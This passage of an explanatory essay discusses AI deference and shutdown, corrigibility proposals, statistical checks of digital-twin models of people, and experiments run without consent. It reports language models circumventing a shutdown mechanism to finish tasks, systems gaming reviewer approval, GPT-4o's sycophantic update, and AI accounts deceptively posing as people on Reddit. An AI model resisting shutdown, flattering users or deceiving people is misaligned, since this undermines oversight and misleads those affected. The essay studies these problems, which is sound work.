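The robot therefore puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The person could not have prevented this, because putting their own block on top would also have been wrong. The same thing happens whenever $b$ is below one third, no matter how rational the robot thinks the person is.

The proposed robot assumes instead that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by starting on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean that both should go there. It gets the right answer after one move, whatever it believed at first. The proof of this requires a nearly perfectly rational person who anticipates the robot's reasoning, a complete list of goals, and a task in which the person can signal the goal without doing the task less well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac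 argue that such a robot responds better to people even if this model of them is inaccurate. But a person who wanted the other shape and started at the side without meaning it as a signal would get the wrong one from this robot.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant could learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person acts on a preference that only they can see, and the assistant responds to the action. If both follow suitable learning rules, they achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have, apart from a shortfall that, averaged per round, becomes negligible. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

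This guarantee covers joint performance and doesn't require the assistant to accept a correction. The person must know their preference in every round and follow a particular learning algorithm. The assistant must see how well each round went, which the diary assistant often can't. The guarantee allows preferences to change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning without this condition.

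### Deference as a fixed requirement

In all these arguments, whether the system defers depends on a calculation that uses its model of people, which may be wrong. As Neth observes, the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, designers have to get the system's starting beliefs about those preferences right instead, which may be just as hard.

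The alternative is to require the system to defer regardless of what it believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. For the diary assistant, whose results range from −50 to +10, a bonus of more than 60 points for waiting would have that effect. The system waits even if it is certain what the person wants, and even if the person is irrational.

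Waiting doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that a system can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while resisting correction. To show that the proposed system benefits people on average, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer who switches it off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. Waiting also takes up people's attention, even when the answer is hardly in doubt.

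Such a requirement is also hard to build into a system. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off switch, even when they must give something up to do so. Instructing a system to allow shutdown may not be enough either. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got round a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

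Uncertainty is a sensible basis for deciding when to ask permission, but the case for a fixed rule is stronger once somebody has said no. Suppose the diary assistant trusts model A's 99% forecast, believes that its user answers wrongly 10% of the time, and overrules a "no". It gains 5 points on average if model A is right. It loses 41 points on average if model B's 60% forecast is right, because the chance of a welcome after a "no" is then only 14%. A "no" is also about four times as likely under model B. Always accepting a "no" therefore gives better results on average if model B had more than about a 3% chance of being right before the user answered. An assistant that gave model B that much weight would accept the refusal anyway, so the rule only changes what an assistant does if it gave model B less.

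The toddler in the car remains an exception, and designers would have to decide in advance whose refusal counts. That is still a judgement about people, but designers can make it before the system runs, without relying on its forecasts.

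## How to check a model of people, and what the check costs them

Even a small doubt about a model can justify a test when a system is about to act a thousand times. The developer of the diary assistant still has to choose whether to compare the model with old records, ask users how they would feel, measure the model's errors against fresh human answers, let the assistant move some real meetings, or have it do something small just to provoke a response. These tests are listed from least to most intrusive, and the later ones generally show more about how people would react to an action that nobody has tried.

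### Records and questions

People lose only some privacy when a developer tests a model on old records. If the model can't predict how users responded to changes their clients requested, it has failed an easy test, and the developer shouldn't trust it with harder ones. The developer learns much less if the model passes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers often show that a language model reproduces known human results, then use it in a related setting without human data. For example, some have argued that a model that behaves like people in trust games can be used to study human trust in general. A match in the old setting can't rule out a systematic error in the new one.

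A match with human results can also be weaker evidence than it looks. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss, covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human data showed none. If one model had both rates, it would predict an effect about as often whether or not one existed, so its prediction would be no evidence for the effect.

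Records are more useful when something other than human judgement decided who was affected. Suppose a software fault once moved meetings in 300 randomly chosen diaries. The complaints would be better evidence of how users react to unrequested changes than years of ordinary records, because nobody had picked those meetings as suitable to move. However, users might forgive a fault more readily than a deliberate policy.

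The developer can also ask users directly whether they would mind. This takes a minute of their time and can cover an action that no program has ever taken. But users are then predicting their own reactions, and someone who likes the idea may be furious when a confused client rings. The question also has to be about changes they didn't request in general, because permission to move one meeting doesn't show whether they would mind other changes.

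### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

A developer may have a prediction for every user but be able to question only a few. If the developer treats the predictions as real answers, their errors carry over into the results, but ignoring the predictions wastes any information they contain. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the human answers to measure the predictions' average error and then subtracting it.

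Suppose digital twins of 100,000 users predict that 90% would accept unasked changes. The developer puts the question to 100 users chosen at random, and 68 say yes. The twins had predicted 88 acceptances among those 100, so they were 20 points too optimistic. The corrected estimate for all users is 90 − 20 = 70%. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{average prediction for everyone}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big)}_{\text{average error on those asked}},$$

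where $f(X)$ is the prediction for a person and $Y$ is that person's real answer. The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are. The basic version requires that the people questioned come from the same population as everyone else, and that nobody used their answers to build the predictor.

The human answers alone would have given 68%. The adjustment adds two points because the twins' predictions of willingness were slightly lower for these 100 people than for the average user, which suggests an unlucky sample. That inference is credible only if the predictions distinguish willing users from unwilling ones. If their correlation with people's answers is 0.20, the full adjustment adds more noise than it removes, and the 100 answers become only as informative as about 86 unadjusted ones. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the adjustment according to how informative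 the predictions are. Here the best weight is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 68.6%.

With the best weight and unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the human answers. This fraction is also the share of the variance in people's answers that the predictions explain. Combined with the predictions, $n$ human answers then give as precise an estimate as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human answers alone.

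| Correlation between predictions and answers | Most that 100 human answers can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 101 |
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.80 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

The best-documented digital twins have an average correlation of about 0.20, so they add the equivalent of at most four people to a survey of 100, even if a million more twins are simulated. Getting the average right doesn't help either, because the human answers already correct it. In the earlier example of five users rating the assistant, Models A and B got the average right but would add nothing, while Model C's correlation of 0.98 would make 100 human answers as informative as more than 2,500.

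Even the four extra people are not guaranteed, because the developer has to estimate the correlation from the same few answers. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors in this estimate can make the result worse than using the human answers alone. For data that follow a bell curve, the predictions help only if their correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human answers. A correlation of 0.20 therefore helps only with more than 27 answers. Using the same answers to set the weight and to estimate the average also tends to make the result look more precise than it is. Splitting the answers in half avoids this, but a correlation of 0.20 then helps only with more than 54 answers.

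### How many people a language model is worth

Experimenters usually want to compare two groups, which is harder for twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) examined 12 such comparisons, using twins of the same Americans Peng and colleagues had studied. Twins that correctly predict the average response to each condition can reproduce the difference between the groups. To reduce the number of human answers researchers need, the twins also have to predict who will score higher than others in the same group.

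The twins were very bad at this. The median correlation within groups was 0.028, and only two of the 12 exceeded 0.10. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for the twins, but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong.

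Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up for recruiting only 90% of a study's planned participants. This requires a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. At the studies' full size, the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts at each of the 12 comparisons. In a much smaller study, with 114 of a planned 128 people, they did so in 17.8% of attempts at the most favourable comparison. Even that figure may be too high, because small samples produce some high correlations by chance.

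A second test used a survey of how hostile Democrats and Republicans believed each other to be. This should have been easier for the models, because knowing a person's party should help predict their answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.22, and no model could have reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. Newer models came closer to the human averages than older ones from the same company, but weren't always better at predicting how individuals differed. Using 500 human answers to correct the averages reduced the gap between GPT-5.4's estimates for a second group of people and the original survey results from 26 points to under 4. But nobody had asked the second group these questions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the estimates were right for them.

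Prediction-powered inference needs some human answers to the question being studied. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) considers the case where there are none. In its example, a school wants to know what share of its pupils could solve a new test problem, and it has real results for many old ones. For each old problem, a language model simulates pupils' answers, and the school uses the first $k$ of them to estimate the share who solve it, with a margin of error. As $k$ grows, the margin narrows around the model's own average, which may be wrong. In the paper's illustration, 40% of real pupils solve a problem but 60% of simulated ones do, and the margin of error no longer covers the true figure once the school uses 18 or more simulated answers.

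The school chooses the largest $k$ at which the ranges still contain the real result for nearly all of the old problems. Huang and colleagues widen the ranges by a set factor, then divide $k$ by that factor to get the number of people the model is worth. On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of the eight language models tested and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may be worth more.

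A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether 99% or 60% of users would welcome a change they hadn't asked for, but often not whether the true figure is above the break-even point of 83.3%. The number also applies only to questions like those used to calculate it, and a question about moving somebody's client meeting isn't much like one about politics or health.

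A model can be worth 58 people on its own but only four when added to a survey of 100. The first figure reflects how well it predicts typical answers, which is useful when nobody has asked the question, and the second reflects how well it predicts differences between individuals. A developer could in principle treat the model's average as a starting estimate worth 58 people and combine it with the 100 real answers. The result would then depend on the new question resembling the old ones, which prediction-powered inference does not assume.

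### Trials and probes

In a trial, the assistant actually moves meetings for some users, and the developer sees how they react. The developer chooses the users at random, so the result measures the effect of the assistant's action. Prediction-powered inference also works with reactions in place of answers.

Trials can do damage. If model B is right and 40% of users object, moving 50 meetings would lose 700 points, whereas asking the same 50 people a question would lose 50 points. The developer can limit the damage by stopping the trial at the third objection. Under model A, the chance of three or more objections in 50 cases is only 1.4%, so a good feature would probably survive the trial. If model B is right, the third objection would come after seven or eight meetings on average, and the expected loss would be 105 points.

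A small trial also provides little evidence about rare harms. If nobody objects in 50 cases, the true rate of objections could still be almost 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 cases without an objection. Slow effects are even harder to detect. Users may welcome the first few changes and later stop checking their diaries, but a week-long trial would record only their initial approval.

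A probe is an action a system takes mainly to see how someone responds. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had a self-driving car nudge towards another driver's lane to test their driving style. In simulation and in a study with people, this worked significantly better than only watching. The earlier example of a road where half the drivers would let a merging car in shows why. Suppose that when the car edges towards the lane, 90% of the drivers who would yield slow down, but only 10% of the others do. If a driver slows, the chance that they will yield rises from 50% to 90%.

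Moving a little to test whether another driver will slow is safe only if the car can still stop when that driver doesn't. In Mountain View, the Google car's 2 mph return towards the middle of the lane could have been such a test if the software had been designed to stop the car when the bus kept its speed.

The diary assistant could probe its user by moving an unimportant meeting by 15 minutes and waiting for a complaint. Silence would be hard to interpret, since the user may not have noticed, and even clear approval would reveal little about how they would react to larger changes. Probes also impose on people in a way that trials may not, because a trial at least gives users a change that the developer expects them to like. When a robot car edges out to test a driver, the driver has to brake just to give the car information. If drivers learn that robot cars do this, some may stop slowing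 down, and the probe will no longer work.

### Why the check has to be independent

Evidence that helped shape a model is a poor check on it. The simplest case is a test question that was in the training data. A less obvious case is a test on new people that uses the measure the developer trained the system to satisfy.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that human approval of an AI system's work is weaker evidence that the work is good if the system models humans. Its example is an advanced AI system that designs a city's mass transit network and produces plans that look sensible to reviewers. If the system has information about transport but not about its reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good, but if it can predict what they will approve of, it may have found a plan that merely looks good. The paper compares this to a student who studies past exam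 papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

As an invented example, suppose half of all candidate plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system learns to make bad plans so attractive that the same reviewers, applying the same standards, approve 80% of them, that chance falls to 53%.

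Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding models of people wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject a bad design and try again are also selecting for designs that pass the review. If each bad design has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one in ten will pass. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one inside a system that optimises directly for approval.

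Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that making audits less independent increases the risk, but thought that choosing a good training method matters far more. Shah also doubted that full independence is possible, because a system whose results satisfy human preferences must contain some information about those preferences, and is therefore to some degree a model of people. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system needs to know about people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs better transistors needs to know little, even if people rate its work, while one that writes advertisements needs to know a lot.

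By that reasoning, the concern is greatest for the systems discussed here, because predicting people's reactions is part of their task. Their developers can't leave out the model of people, but they can check it against something other than the approval it predicts. For the diary assistant, they might check how often users move a meeting back or whether clients turn up.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

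OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

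The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. Even if the trial's users were all new, that measure wasn't independent of the training. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, the trial would be expected to show high ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the fault, so the ratings may not have been the main reason. In any case, adding more users to the trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model's behaviour by a different standard, even though they couldn't quantify their concern.

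OpenAI promised to block future releases based on such concerns even when user trials look good. It also said it would sometimes add an early testing phase for people who choose to join. Users in its ordinary trials don't choose whether to join each test.

### Tests that people did not agree to

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what they wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, and wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Many people objected that accepting a general policy doesn't amount to agreeing to an experiment on one's mood. The journal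 then published a statement of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

The second experiment deceived its subjects outright. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post well over a thousand comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and the models tailored some comments to personal details that another model had inferred from a user's past posts. The researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment and that the public needed to know about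 the danger. After the moderators revealed the study in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The case for such tests is that acting on an untested model is also an experiment, with more subjects and no plan to learn from it. If a developer releases the diary feature to a million users and model B is right, 400,000 of them will be annoyed. A secret trial on 1,000 users would annoy 400 and could spare the other 399,600. Users who don't know whether they would be picked should prefer the trial, since it could cut their risk of being annoyed from 40% to 0.04%.

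Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found across 16 studies that many people thought it inappropriate to test two policies against each other, even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone without a test. If this objection is mistaken, it discourages companies from checking their products and rewards those that release them untested.

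The argument works only if the developer would otherwise have acted on the untested model. Facebook has a partial defence, because it was already using software to choose which posts people saw, without knowing how this affected them. But the experiment hid cheerful posts to see whether people became gloomier, and users were unlikely to want a feature that did that. The average effect was tiny, but the effect on people who were already depressed could have been larger. The Zurich researchers had no product to release. Without their experiment, the forum's members wouldn't have seen those comments at all, so the study didn't protect them from anything worse.

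The Zurich researchers could also have recruited volunteers and told them that some of the comments would come from AI, without revealing which. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary forum users, which would have made the results less realistic. That loss has to be weighed against deceiving people about rape and trauma in a place where they had asked for honest argument. Secret tests can also spoil later evidence, because people who suspect they are in an experiment may stop reacting naturally.

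Testing without consent is easiest to defend when the developer is about to act anyway, each version being tested would be acceptable on its own, and the developer will use the result to decide what happens to the people at risk. It is worse than acting on an untested model when the test exposes people to something harmful or deceptive that they would otherwise have avoided. If the developer can ask for consent without distorting the result, neither testing without consent nor acting on an untested model is easy to justify.

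The diary assistant's developer can ask users to agree to a month in which the assistant may move a client meeting without warning. They would know that it might happen but not when, so their reactions should be fairly natural. But the volunteers will probably be more tolerant than other users. Suppose 30% of users join and 95% of them welcome the changes, but only 50% of the others would. The overall rate is then 63.5%, and releasing the feature to everyone would lose about 12 points per meeting, while offering it only to volunteers would gain 7.

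To find out whether users would agree to a trial, it is better to describe it to a separate group of real users and ask whether they would have agreed than to have digital twins predict the answer. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were too accepting of algorithms, so a twin's consent would be another untested prediction, and its error would probably favour the developer.

None of this covers the client, who never signed up for the assistant, or the bus driver, whom a car can't consult. On public roads, regulators decide on everyone's behalf which tests to allow. Nobody does this for assistants that manage diaries, but the developer could at least ask some clients afterwards whether they minded, and end the trial if many did.
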